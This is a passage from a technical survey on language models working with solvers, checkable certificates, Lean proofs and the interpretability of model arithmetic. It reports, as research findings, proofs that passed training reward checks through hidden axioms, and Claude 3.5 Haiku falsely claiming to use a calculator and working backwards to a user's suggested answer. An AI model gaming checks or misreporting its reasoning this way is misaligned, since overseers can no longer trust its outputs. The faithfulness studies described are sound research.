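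The models received 509 routes through 210 Python programs and had to find inputs that would make the program follow each route. The routes averaged 233 statements, and the models' average answer times ranged from 12 to 347 seconds. CrossHair averaged 13.0 seconds per program, and 13 of the 14 models took longer than that on a single route. The times aren't directly comparable, because CrossHair generates inputs for a whole program and can't target a chosen route, and because the models ran on remote hardware.

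The slowest case for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, took 361 seconds. CrossHair did not finish that case within its 600-second limit. A model always stops within a bounded time, but its answer may be wrong. The best model found a correct input for 65.6% of the routes, and on most routes with more than 50 branches, even the strongest models were right less than 40% of the time. Newer models would probably be faster and more accurate.

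Wrong inputs are easy to detect in this task because running the program shows which path it takes. A system can therefore run the solver with a time limit, use a model if the solver fails, and check the model's answer by running the program. In large real-world projects, the system may have to start with the model. CrossHair could not run on the large projects that Wang and colleagues used, partly because it needs type information that programmers often leave out. On those projects, o4-mini's tests raised the share of code lines run during testing from 81.1% to 86.5%, although only 53.7% of its tests ran successfully.

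### Learned guidance for solvers

Models can also shorten a solver's search. Wang and colleagues describe recent systems that combine language models with existing symbolic execution tools. They suggest that a model could also choose which paths the tool should explore first, or discard paths that no input can follow.

Using a model to discard routes is riskier than using it to order the search. In a second test, the models classified 2,010 routes as possible, impossible or leading to a division by zero. Only 18% of the routes that DeepSeek-R1 called impossible really were. A tool that relied on those answers would have skipped most of the routes that lead to a crash, which are the ones a tester wants to find. If the model had only reordered the search, its mistakes would have wasted time, but the tool could still have reached every route.

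The guidance also has to use little energy. Suppose a solver makes 10,000 choices per second on a core that draws one watt. Generating a single token with Qwen 3 32B at each choice would use 3,120 J for every joule the search uses. A large model is therefore worth calling only rarely, and guidance at every choice has to come from a very small network or from the solver's own rules.

Szeider's streamliners, which are extra constraints that a model suggests, meet both conditions because the model writes them only once and the original search still runs. On some scheduling puzzles they saved about ten hours of search. That much search would use 36,000 J on a one-watt core, about the energy of 115,000 Qwen tokens, so the model can write at length and still save energy.

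## Answers that can be checked without trusting their source

When a model proposes an input that should send a program down a certain path, anyone can run the program to check. External solvers can make answers to many other problems checkable by supplying a certificate with the answer. The checker that reads the certificate doesn't need to know how the solver works, so a person who distrusts the solver can still believe the answer. Certificates for solutions are usually short, but those showing that no solution exists can be enormous.

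### A filled grid and a two-line proof

A Sudoku player fills a nine-by-nine grid, starting from some given digits called clues, so that every row, every column and each of nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The finished grid is its own certificate, because a checker only has to confirm that the clues are unchanged and that no digit repeats in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. This means reading each of the 81 cells only a few times, which takes a computer far less than a thousandth of a second. The check is the same whether a SAT solver, Percepta's compiled transformer or a lucky guess produced the grid.

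A published puzzle should have only one solution, but checking a finished grid does not establish that no other solution exists. To test this, a solver can add the condition that at least one cell must differ from the grid. If the new problem is unsatisfiable, the solution is unique. An unsatisfiable result has no grid to check, so its certificate has to be a proof.

A formula with two variables is enough to show how such a proof works:

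1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four possible assignments breaks one of these conditions, which SAT researchers call clauses. A person can try all four, but this is impractical with thousands of variables, so the solver keeps a clausal proof log, a list of the new clauses it derives during its search. The log ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. For this formula, the log needs only two lines, the clause "a" and then the empty clause.

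The checker reads the log one line at a time. To test "a", it supposes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false. This contradiction shows that the formula implies a, so the checker adds "a" to the list of clauses it may use. To test the empty clause, the checker supposes nothing. Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This contradiction follows from the formula alone, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

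The checker only looks for clauses that leave a single possibility open and follows them until it reaches a contradiction or runs out of consequences, without guessing or searching. If clause 4 were missing and a faulty solver wrote the same two lines, the checker would still accept "a", but it would then find that a and b can both be true and reject the empty clause.

To call a plan optimal is also to claim that something does not exist, namely a better plan. In the bakery problem, the solver found that 20 trays of rolls and 10 of loaves earn €140. The certificate that this is optimal can be two numbers, 14 and 2. Adding 14 times the constraint R + L ≤ 30 to 2 times the constraint 2L − R ≤ 0 gives 12R + 18L ≤ 420. Dividing by three gives 4R + 6L ≤ 140, so no plan that meets the constraints earns more than €140. The baker can check this by hand without knowing how the solver found the numbers.

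### Software designed for checking

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. For example, given 91 and 35, an extended version of Euclid's method returns their greatest common divisor, 7, with the numbers 2 and −5 as the certificate. A checker confirms that 7 divides both 91 and 35 and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any common divisor of 91 and 35 divides the left side of that equation, so it also divides 7 and cannot be larger than 7.

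The same idea would have exposed one of the errors Sato found. GPT-5.2 answered that a network of points needed three colours when two were enough. A network needs more than two colours exactly when it contains a ring with an odd number of points. This network had no such ring, so an algorithm that had to show one could not have given the wrong answer.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, extends the idea to programs from untrusted authors. The program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) applies the same principle to language models. A model writes an outline of a proof, and a small program breaks the outline into separate goals. An external solver may settle a goal,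 but the goal counts as failed unless the solver returns a valid certificate. The solver therefore stays outside the trusted base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its answers to be reliable.

The proof assistant Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Its automatic procedures, called tactics, search for proofs, and users can add their own. All tactics produce proofs in one basic language, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules of the logic. A bug in a tactic may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept a false theorem unless the kernel also has a bug that lets the faulty proof through.

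### Solvers and kernels have bugs

External solvers are complicated programs, and researchers have found many errors in them by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. The difficulty is knowing the right answer to each generated problem. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) avoided this difficulty by combining pairs of formulas with the same known verdict in a way that preserves the verdict. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading SMT solvers. Developers fixed most of the bugs, but 29 of the 45 affected soundness, which shows that even a mature solver can return a wrong verdict with no outward sign of trouble.

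The SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, requires proofs of unsatisfiability in its main track. The organisers can easily check a satisfying assignment, but without a proof they could only compare an unsatisfiable verdict with the verdicts of other solvers, and on the hardest formulas there may be none. A bug that cuts the search short also makes a solver faster, so without proofs a faulty solver could score higher in a contest that rewards speed.

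With a certificate, users can trust the checker instead of the solver, and the checker is much smaller. Researchers have proved some checkers correct in proof assistants. The remaining risk is in the proof assistant's kernel, and kernels have had bugs too. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a public list of critical bugs, some of which would have allowed a user to prove a false statement.

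A second kernel offers some protection against this. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a team of AI agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The project also ran the proof through NanoDa, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, after making four changes to the checker that left its logical rules alone. According to Lean's news list, a public benchmark of independent checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, opened in spring 2026. Two checkers can still share a mistake, as Butler and Finelli warned about separately written programs, especially if the mistake is in the rules that both implement.

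A more common danger is a proof that a correct kernel accepts because it rests on an extra assumption. Lean's placeholder `sorry` lets a user leave a gap in a proof and return to it later. Internally, Lean fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. Jiang and colleagues discuss audits of the programs that decide whether a model in training earns a reward for a proof. Some of these programs compiled the file and searched its text for forbidden words, and they let through proofs with hidden axioms. A stricter kernel-level check rejected some of those proofs. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who receives a proof should always read that list.

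#### Hidden assumptions in computer algebra

Computer algebra systems usually return an answer without a proof. Jiang and colleagues warn that the answer may depend on hidden assumptions, on conventions about which of several values to return, or on numerical approximation. For example, Mathematica gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). That formula is correct except when n is −1, where it divides by zero and the right answer is the logarithm of x. Mathematica's convention for roots also makes `(-8)^(1/3)` the complex number 1 + √3 i, whereas many students would say that the cube root of −8 is −2.

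Many algebraic answers are easy to check. Anyone can check the factorization (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) by multiplying it out and comparing the result with the original cubic. But a check can rely on the same assumption as the answer. Differentiating xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) gives back xⁿ after the factor n + 1 cancels, but that cancellation is invalid when n = −1, which is exactly where the formula is wrong. A proof assistant makes the assumption explicit. Lean's library theorem that x/x equals 1, for example, requires a proof that x is not zero.

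#### What to record for each call

Jiang and colleagues recommend that a system keep five things for every call to an external tool. For the bakery problem, the record might look like this:

| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| The input, with its version | The baker's sentence and that day's prices |
| The assumptions | The bakery sells every tray it makes |
| The encoding | Maximise 4R + 6L subject to R + L ≤ 30 and R ≥ 2L |
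| The output | 20 trays of rolls and 10 of loaves, €140, optimal |
| The status of any certificate or reconstructed proof | Multipliers 14 and 2, checked |

To reconstruct a proof, a proof assistant uses a solver's result as a guide and derives the same result through its own kernel. If the last line of the record is "none", the record is still useful, because the reader then knows that the solver is part of the trusted base. The encoding line would show the reversed constraint from the bakery example, 2R ≥ L, but someone would still have to read the line to notice it.

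Jiang and colleagues also suggest measuring how often a system can recover a certificate, whether it detects when a tool has failed, and whether its results still hold when the assumptions change, in addition to how many problems it solves.

### Keeping the checker and dropping the solver

Fast checking may also be a reason to do without a solver. If a checker can confirm a Sudoku grid in an instant, a network can propose grids until one passes. Every accepted grid is then correct, and the network's error rate affects only how long the system takes. This weakens the premises about errors and checking, because both would now support keeping a small checker instead of a large solver.

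In *Position* (ICML 2026), Kong, Zhang and Liu use Sudoku to argue for symbolic software. They report that neural Sudoku solvers can be very accurate on puzzles like those they trained on but keep breaking the rules on other kinds, even when their confidence scores are high. Checking a completed n-by-n grid takes a number of steps proportional to n², while finding a solution may take exponentially many. Kong, Zhang and Liu conclude that where the rules are strict and checking takes little computation, developers should combine networks with symbolic methods rather than rely on learning alone.

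Kong and colleagues' comparison of checking with solving supports using a checker more directly than it supports using a solver. It shows that a network's grid should be checked before anyone uses it, but a network could still produce the grid. They also want networks to help symbolic solvers by learning which choices to try first and by turning images into symbols. That part of their proposal needs another reason for keeping the solver.

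One reason to keep a solver is that its search is complete, so with enough time it either finds a solution or proves that there is none. Repeated guessing by a network can also work well. If a network solves a difficult puzzle on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts all fail about 11% of the time and thirty attempts about 0.1% of the time. But guessing, like voting, fails when the network makes the same mistake every time, and the failures then don't show whether the puzzle is too hard for the network or has no solution.

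The other reason is computation. The solver needs less than the network on a Sudoku puzzle, but the network can need less where the solver's search grows very large. The objection therefore largely succeeds for problems that ask for a solution. The checker is essential, and the solver is one of several ways to find a candidate solution for it to check.

### When the answer is "no solution exists"

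The objection is much weaker when the answer is negative, because the certificate may be longer than anything a network could practically write. One example is the question of whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to show that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way and the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

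The certificate for the first half is a list of 7,824 colours, which takes up less than a kilobyte at one bit per colour. The certificate for the second half is a proof log of almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as large. The solver ran for about two days on 800 processor cores, and the team then checked the proof with a separate program. They also published a compressed 68-gigabyte version, from which others can reconstruct the full log.

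A network that replaced the solver would have to generate the Pythagorean log itself. If one token covers four characters, 200 terabytes is about 50 trillion tokens. A single stream producing 1,200 tokens per second would take about 1,300 years. At the 17 cents per million tokens that Naik and colleagues paid for gpt-oss-120b, the log would cost about $8.5 million, while running the solver for two days on 800 rented cores at five cents an hour each would cost about $1,900. Many copies of the model could work in parallel, but they would still need to produce nearly 400 times as many tokens as even OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which used about 130 billion output tokens according to Jiang and colleagues.

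If the network wrote the proof log itself, the checker would reject any wrong line and the network could try that line again. Reliability would therefore not be the main obstacle, but the log would still be very long. The network could avoid writing each line by creating a program that searches for the proof and logs its steps, but that program would be an external solver.

#### Shorter proofs

A network might instead find a much shorter proof than the solver's. For example, anyone can see by counting that 21 letters can't go into 20 pigeonholes without two sharing a hole. A SAT solver that works only by combining clauses cannot use that argument. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that for this family of problems, the length of any proof that combines clauses in the standard way grows exponentially with the number of holes. Richer proof formats avoid this growth, but the solver has to find the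 right extra definitions to use them.

A model that recognises the counting argument can write it in Lean in a few lines, and the kernel can check it at once. In such a case, a network with a checker costs far less than the solver and gives a clearer proof. But nobody knows a short argument for the Pythagorean triples, and most unsatisfiable problems from engineering, such as showing that a circuit design has no fault, don't have one. These need long proofs, which ordinary software produces far more cheaply than a network.

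Long certificates are also slow to check. Kommuru and colleagues note that checking a certificate can take most of the running time for some goals. Users who need answers quickly may therefore switch certificates off, and then they have to trust the solver.

### What a verdict of "verified" rests on

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) shows both how useful solvers can be alongside a proof assistant and how easily a system can skip the certificate. It uses language models to prove that machines such as robots and aircraft stay safe or stable, given equations for their motion. One common method looks for a barrier, a boundary around the starting area that the machine can never cross to reach an unsafe area.

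In the running example, the machine's state is a point in a plane. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposes a steering rule and a barrier, which is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The system then has to prove four statements: the steering stays within the machine's limits, the starting area lies inside the barrier, the unsafe area lies outside it, and the machine moves inwards at every point on the barrier.

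SMT solvers proved the first three statements. The fourth contains a cosine and covers an unbounded region, so only one of the four available solvers could attempt it, and it timed out after 30 seconds. The system then passed the statement to a model that writes Lean proofs. The model's first two attempts failed, but it used the error messages to write a third, which the Lean kernel accepted.

The full system verified 81 of 105 such problems (77.1%). A single proposal with no feedback would have succeeded on 63. The system verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. Earlier tools supported 51 of the problems and verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues removed the tools' approximations. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51.

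These results favour the separate solver, since the system would have solved 21 fewer problems without it. They are weaker evidence for certificates. Of the 296 statements behind the 81 successes, the system accepted 253 because an SMT solver returned "unsatisfiable", with no proof that could be checked. Lean's kernel checked the other 43. Based on the shares Cao and colleagues report, 52 of the 81 problems relied entirely on the solvers' verdicts. The solvers are therefore part of the trusted base, and the fuzzing results show that SMT solvers sometimes return wrong verdicts.

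Sending everything to Lean would shrink the trusted base, but it would be slower and prove fewer problems. In a separate test on the 81 successful problems, Lean alone proved only 64. On problems described by polynomials, it took an average of 512 seconds per proved problem, compared with 1.65 seconds for the solvers. The longer time includes a model's repeated attempts to write each proof, so it does not measure the kernel's own speed. It would be better to have the solver find the answer and Lean reconstruct a proof from the solver's log. Some proof assistants already do this for certain kinds of problem, and it would keep most of the solver's speed without requiring anyone to trust its answer.

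### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics provided a much larger test of models and checkers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a formal proof that a machine can check. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean proofs for "many" of them and more to follow.

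*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures are compatible because 42% of the 372 families is about 156, and each family contains about two manuscripts on average. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about 42%, although it may have repeated the earlier figure.

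The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to a sign error that invalidated a construction on which all three relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. A kernel rejects a step that fails because of a wrong sign, but a human reader can easily miss the error, especially among hundreds of papers. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

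Even a Lean proof may cover only part of a paper. In one family, about the volumes of convex shapes, the formal proofs include the main geometric bounds but omit a set of related inequalities from the same manuscripts. In another, the proof covers a new result about the zeros of functions related to the Riemann hypothesis but not the paper's applications of it. Jiang and colleagues therefore want reports to list the statements a checker has confirmed, instead of calling a whole family verified.

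A language model wrote the arguments for the formalised results, and a small kernel confirmed them. The kernel's check does not depend on how the model found the proofs. This is strong evidence that a checker can be enough without a solver when a short proof exists. Outsiders can rerun the check without access to the model. To check the other results, they have to read the manuscripts, which is slow. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

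#### Later results

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument. The Lean proof may therefore establish the theorem but provide little evidence about whether the published explanation is right.

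On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that limits how quickly any algorithm can solve SAT problems in the worst case. If the disproof is correct, proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable may not have to grow as fast as researchers had assumed, because the record of a run by an algorithm proved correct can serve as a proof. A correct disproof would not make today's solvers faster. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI formalised the argument in Lean a day after its model produced it, and that three specialists will lead an independent review.

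OpenAI also says that its model has proved the existence of the quantum field theories in the Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what happens to the proof, and wants to be convinced that it is correct before publishing anything. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee have no argument to read or certificate to check.

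## Auditing computation that happens inside the weights

When an answer comes without a certificate, an auditor has to examine how the system produced it. If a model calls Python to add 36 and 59, the log contains the line `print(36+59)`, the interpreter's version and the output, 95, so the auditor can run the line again. The log does not show how the processor added the numbers, but the auditor does not need to know that.

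If the network does the sum itself, the record depends on the method:

| How the system gets 95 | What the record contains | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Python | The code, the version and the output | Run the code again |
| Learned shortcut | The answer, plus the activations if someone saved them | Try to interpret the activations |
| Written-out steps | Text such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" | Check each line |
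| Compiled program | The program and a trace of every instruction | Replay the program in an ordinary interpreter |

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research tries to work out how a network computes by studying its activations. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, and traced which features influenced others as the model produced an answer.

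The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description was wrong, because the same features as before had produced the answer. The researchers think a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them by a separate process. An auditor who asks a model for its method may therefore get a plausible description of a method the model did not use.

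The same feature also works where nobody would think to log a calculation. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A log of tool calls would not include this sum, because the model computed it without calling a tool.

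#### Numbers on circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located an addition mechanism more precisely in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

The model represents each number by positions on several circles. Each circle works like a clock face and records the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The model adds on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, this gives a remainder of 0 on the circle for 2 and a remainder of 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. The circles for larger divisors distinguish more numbers but place neighbouring ones close together, so the circles for smaller divisors help to separate them. Switching off the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even made the model more likely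 to be off by one.

Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in the feed-forward part of one layer. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that part of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%.

An auditor of this model would know where to look for the sum, which can help explain a wrong answer. When the model named the wrong month, the researchers copied its internal sum into an ordinary addition prompt to see which number came out. In 63% of these tests the number was right (for example, 30 for twenty months after October), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

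Goodfire's summary of its own interpretability research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls this account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size to change the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the result. The drop from 95% to 86% suggests that they missed some neurons. They also did not study how the model converts a number back into a month.

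#### Carries that nearly happen

Longer sums need carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles them in 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. To get the carry into each column, the model seems to estimate a quantity that grows smoothly with the digits to the right and round it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

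A small error in 1.51 does not change the carry. But if the two columns to the right each add up to 9, the quantity is 0.99, and a small error can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. This fits the mistakes that Bie and colleagues found in columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read one quantity from a network's activations. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, probes could recover both the wrong digit and the right one from the same activations. The researchers compared two such signals to detect and correct errors while the model ran. This is roundabout for addition, since a line of Python gives the right digit. It would be more useful for computations that are hard to redo, but researchers need correct answers to train the probes.

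#### What an explanation is worth

Some of these findings may apply across models. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that different model families share wave-like representations of numbers. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several rival explanations of how models calculate, including symbolic pattern matching, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as an open problem.

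A good explanation of how a network works can save an auditor a lot of testing. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analysed a small network trained to add whole numbers, predicted a rare kind of sum that it would handle badly, and confirmed the prediction with experiments. Explanations are harder to apply when a network does more than one task. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that when small networks learned subtraction as well as addition, some of the components used for addition came to be used for both.

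According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's method for tracing a model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The published examples are also ones where the method worked. An auditor can currently learn something about how a model adds two small numbers, but cannot routinely inspect every sum it does.

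### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model that writes out its steps leaves a record that anyone can read. The record is faithful if the written steps caused the answer. If the model got the answer some other way, the steps may look just as convincing.

The Anthropic study compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working with its activations. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the activations showed it working out the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The study found no sign of a calculation, but its method could have missed one. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755.

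An auditor can often verify an exact computation even if the written steps are not faithful to what the network did. If a model works out 47 × 36 from correct partial products, those lines prove the answer. The same check would expose the invented cosine, because that line is false. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check the lines separately, or when the auditor wants to use the text to predict how the model will handle other problems.

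#### Editing the steps

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a model's written steps and seeing whether the answer changes with them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to twelve open models on four kinds of task. In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer.

In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a number of points, and gives a score. Suppose three items are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The model marks them true, true and false, and gives a score of 5. The researchers change the second item to false and ask for the score again. A faithful model should now give 3. They also make the opposite kind of edit, replacing a list the model got wrong with the correct one.

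In a fact-checking task, the models' answers agreed with their own steps in about 72% of cases on average before any edit to the steps. Only about 49% agreed both before and after an edit. In three of the four tasks, the average drop was around 18 to 23 percentage points. The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake, which is a problem for a supervisor who hopes to fix an answer by fixing the steps.

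In the task most relevant to absorbed computation, a model traces a short Python function, writing down the value of each variable, and then gives the function's output. Qwen-3 32B's output agreed with its own trace in 66% of cases, but it agreed both before and after an edit to the trace in only 24%. For the largest model, with 235 billion weights, the figures were 74% and 16%. Somov and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can work out the output directly from the function and tend to ignore the trace.

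When an edited trace contradicts the function, a model that ignores the trace and returns the function's real output is giving a useful answer. The researchers therefore also tried telling the models that someone might have edited the steps and that the steps should take priority. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B was consistent before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% in the chemistry task but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Either way, an auditor who reads such a trace cannot assume that the output came from it.

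The test used only open models, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off. Models that reason at length may depend more on the text they write, because a long computation does not fit into a single pass through the layers. The test may therefore understate how faithful written steps are in long computations, where auditors need them most.

#### Moving the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models use a tool for the last step. In the chemistry task, the model writes a call such as `tool([True, False, False])` instead of the score, and ordinary code adds up the points. In most combinations of model and task, the drop after an edit shrank to less than three percentage points. Two of the smallest models still had drops of 26 and 18 points in the chemistry task, partly because they struggled to write a correct call.

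Some of this improvement follows from the design, because the code receives only the list in the call and the model cannot substitute an answer it reached another way. The remaining error is that the model can still pass the old list instead of the edited one. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the original drop for Qwen-3 8B in fact-checking as 41 points in one place and 63 in another.

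The log of such a tool call shows which list produced the score, and anyone can add up the points again. It does not show why the model marked an item as true, so the tool makes the addition easy to audit but not the model's earlier judgement.

Training was a less dependable remedy. The researchers trained models on pairs of responses, one that followed the edited steps and one that ignored them. In the chemistry task, this raised Qwen-3 8B's consistency before and after an edit from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but consistency stayed at about 30%. A model can become much more accurate without its written steps becoming a better guide to its answers.

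### Is a compiled program more transparent than a tool?

Percepta's compiled transformer writes a line of trace for every instruction. Tzamos and the blog at austegard.com both describe this as an advantage over opaque tool calls. But how much of a tool call an outsider can see depends on what the tool logs. An ordinary WebAssembly interpreter can print the stack after each instruction, Python can report each line it runs, and SAT solvers can write proof logs. Developers often leave detailed logging off because it slows a program down, whereas the transformer always has to write its trace because the trace is also its memory.

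The trace has an advantage over an ordinary language model's text because the network reads its operands from the trace. If someone changed `05` to `06` in the trace for 3 + 5 before the addition, the network should write `09` for the sum, and so pass the test that Qwen-3 32B usually failed.

That holds only if the weights implement the interpreter. A network with other weights could produce lines in the same format but get some of them wrong. Even the intended weights can give wrong results when the arithmetic runs out of precision, as in the lookup of address 4,097. The trace would then contain a wrong value but no sign of the cause, because it records only the results of the lookups, which happen in the activations.

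An auditor can check the transformer's execution by replaying the program in an ordinary interpreter and comparing the two traces line by line. This would catch every wrong step, but unlike checking a filled Sudoku grid, it takes as much work as the original computation. Once the interpreter has finished, the auditor has its answer and no longer needs the transformer's.

The alternative is to check the weights themselves. If the builders publish their compiler, anyone can rerun it and confirm that it produces the same weights. Auditors must then trust the compiler as well. Any further training would change the weights and break the match unless the developers froze the compiled part, and freezing it conflicts with the hope of training the program and the rest of the model together.

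Later versions may also be harder to audit, because Tzamos suggests compiling programs directly into the weights so that they need not appear as tokens. The record would then no longer include the program, and an auditor would have to recover it from the weights or trust the builders' description. Spivack expects internal execution to make systems more opaque, since people can at least watch today's tool calls. This objection is fair for programs hidden in the weights but too strong for Percepta's current network, whose program and trace are both readable.

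### Proofs about the weights

A proof that a network's weights do what they should would let an auditor trust the network's trace, or even a bare answer, without replaying anything. Reluplex (2017) and Marabou (2019) are solvers that can prove properties of small relu networks by treating the network as a set of constraints and searching for an input that breaks the property. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof ran the network on every possible list. Shorter proofs used an understanding of how the weights find the largest number, but they generally guaranteed a lower accuracy.

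Mohsenvand's arithmetic network avoids this trade-off, because he designed its steps to have so few possible cases that a program can run them all.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries to prove things about circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. His main example is closing a quotation, where the network has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark. He aims to prove four claims about a circuit for a stated list of prompts:

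- It makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to a prompt that should not matter do not affect the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one prompt.
- Small disturbances to the network's last internal state do not change the choice.

In a tiny transformer with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, he proved all four claims for a task with quotation marks and a similar task with brackets. Each task had 128 possible prompts.

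#### A circuit built for the proof

The larger experiment used a model about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Somani first searched the trained model for a small circuit that performed the whole task. One circuit for brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. Ordinary attention also multiplies variables together, which produces formulas that solvers handle badly.

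He therefore changed the model to make a proof possible. He removed its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations in each layer, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to read by fixed rules. He then froze all the other weights and trained only the parts attached to the two programs. The final circuit has three connections and needs only one of the programs. It satisfies all four claims on 1,280 prompts. The whole verification took 67 seconds. The changes made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

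Somani notes that the result applies to the modified model, not the original, and covers only those 1,280 prompts and the choice between the two quotation marks. A solver found an input outside that list on which the circuit fails. The proof also uses exact fractions, whereas the hardware that runs the model rounds its numbers.

The proof covers only one route through the network, so it does not guarantee an auditor anything about the other computation that can affect the output. When Somani disabled both program heads, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the untouched weights already contained another way of doing most of the task.

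Running the model on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to establish the first claim. The proof adds most to the fourth claim, because testing can't cover the infinitely many possible disturbances.

Solvers can also show that an explanation is wrong. In a separate experiment, Somani produced a short program to describe how a network keeps track of quotation marks. The program agreed with the network on every example used to build it, but a solver then found a three-token input on which they differed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the network chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

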